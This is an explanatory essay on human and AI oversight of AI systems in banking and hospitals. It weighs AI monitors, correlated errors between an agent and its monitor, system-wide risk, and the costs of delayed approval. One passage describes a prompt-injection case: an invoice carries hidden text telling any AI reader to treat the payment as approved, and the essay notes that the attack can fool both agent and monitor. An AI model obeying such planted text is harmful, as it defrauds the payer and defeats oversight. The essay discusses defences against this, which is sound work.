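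*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and proposes checks on them. It borrows from democratic theory, in which institutions plan for officials who fail or abuse their power. The checks include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve and having several people decide together. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* likewise treats some distrust as socially useful when proper oversight channels it.

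In a hospital, pharmacists could take turns on the approval queue and write a reason whenever they approved an unusually high dose. A colleague from another department could recheck a random sample. These steps take time. If three people sign every order, each may assume that the others have read it. Rechecking a sample partly avoids this problem because the first pharmacist doesn't know which orders a colleague will see.

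### AI that monitors AI

The argument for AI monitors is that they can check more steps than a person can, and faster. According to The Asian Banker, the Board's June draft noted that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. If each of an agent's 300 steps has a 0.1% chance of an error, about 26% of its tasks will contain at least one error. A person who approves the final action may see none of those steps, while a second model can check them all as they happen. IOSCO reported in May 2026 that some of its members were experimenting with this approach, which it calls "AI as a judge".

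Both models may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and its monitor normally catches 90% of them, so 10 get through. If 30 of the errors come from a misconception that the agent and monitor share, the monitor catches none of those and 63 of the other 70, so 37 get through. A test with planted errors could still show a 90% catch rate, because the testers might not think to include errors that come from the shared misconception.

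The same attack can also work on both models. For example, an invoice may contain hidden text telling any AI that reads it to treat the payment as approved. A monitor is less vulnerable to this attack if it compares the payment with the supplier's record and never reads the invoice. People should still examine a random sample of what the monitor passes. Whoever decides to rely on the monitor should be accountable for its failures, since software can't be.

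A reviewer or monitor inside one bank cannot see what happens across the market. In November 2026, after examining what could happen if many agents responded to similar information, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify market volatility and liquidity shortages (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Ten banks' agents might each propose a sensible sale, and a careful reviewer at each bank might approve it, but together the sales could cause prices to collapse.

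Approving each decision more carefully wouldn't prevent that. GFMA argues that dependence on a few AI providers is a risk to the whole system, which individual firms shouldn't have to manage alone. In September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A switch for a whole market would need careful design, because some of the agents it stopped might be the only buyers left.

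### What waiting costs

GFMA welcomed the Board's recognition that not adopting AI can also create risks. Delay is one such risk and is easy to overlook, because nobody files an incident report when a payment arrives late or a patient goes unseen.

Since October 2024, UK rules have let banks delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank must cover any interest and charges that the delay causes. But that may not make up for the harm to a customer who loses a flat, and is left without a home, because the deposit arrived late.

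Suppose a language model searches old scan reports and finds 500 patients with suspicious lung spots that nobody followed up. If a doctor must approve every letter inviting a patient back, and has time for 20 a day, the last patient waits five weeks. A needless letter causes worry and perhaps an unnecessary scan, but a delay could give a cancer time to spread. The hospital could send letters for the clearest cases immediately and have the doctor review the doubtful ones.

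Requiring a person to approve every high-impact decision can leave patients who have no doctor without treatment. The World Health Organization expects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030. If someone's blood pressure prescription runs out and the next appointment is in six weeks, the realistic alternative to an AI renewal may be six weeks without tablets. But the same argument can be used to excuse poor care for people who have no other choice. The Kenyan trial of a language model found no clear benefit to patients' health, so developers also have to prove that using AI is better than no care at all.

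Strict approval would probably do more harm than good in one use of AI in stroke care. Some hospitals use predictive rather than generative software to spot a blocked brain artery on a scan and alert the team that removes clots. The international scheme for medical software would put this in category III, the second highest, because the alert guides the treatment of a critical condition. So a rule requiring approval of every high-impact output would probably cover it.

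Atte Meretoja and colleagues estimated in 2017 that each minute saved before clot removal gives the average patient 4.2 more days of healthy life. Suppose the software sends 100 alerts, of which 80 are for patients whom the team goes on to treat. If a radiologist has to approve each alert and this adds 20 minutes, those 80 patients lose about 18 years of healthy life between them. In return, the team avoids 20 needless calls. (The numbers of alerts and the delay are invented.)

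Patients don't need that approval for protection, because a doctor looks at the scan before operating. Unlike the call, the operation can't be reversed, so the approval belongs before the operation.

### When a good average isn't enough

Suppose a language model drafts 100,000 hospital drug orders and gets 100 wrong, while doctors writing the same orders would get 500 wrong. The model looks five times safer, so a manager might propose removing the pharmacist who approves its drafts.

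But the model and the doctors may make different kinds of errors. If 2% of the model's errors are fatal, they cause two deaths. If only 0.1% of the doctors' errors are fatal, because most are small slips, they cause an average of 0.5 deaths. The model's errors would then kill four times as many people, even though it is far more accurate. A pharmacist who caught three-quarters of the model's fatal errors would reduce the deaths to the doctors' level.

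At £6 per review, checking all the orders would cost £600,000 and prevent 1.5 deaths, or £400,000 per death prevented. If the fatal errors all occurred among 5,000 orders for a few dangerous drugs, reviewing only those would cost £30,000, or £20,000 per death. (All these numbers are invented too.) The hospital would have to be confident that it had listed the right drugs, because a fatal combination of two ordinary medicines would go unreviewed.

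Human approval may not be the best protection, even for high-impact decisions. Vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, is given into a vein and is nearly always fatal if someone injects it into the spinal fluid. A hospital can have a pharmacist check the route on every order, but it can also supply the drug in a small infusion bag instead of a syringe, which makes a spinal injection much less likely. The bag doesn't prevent an overdose, so someone still has to check the dose.
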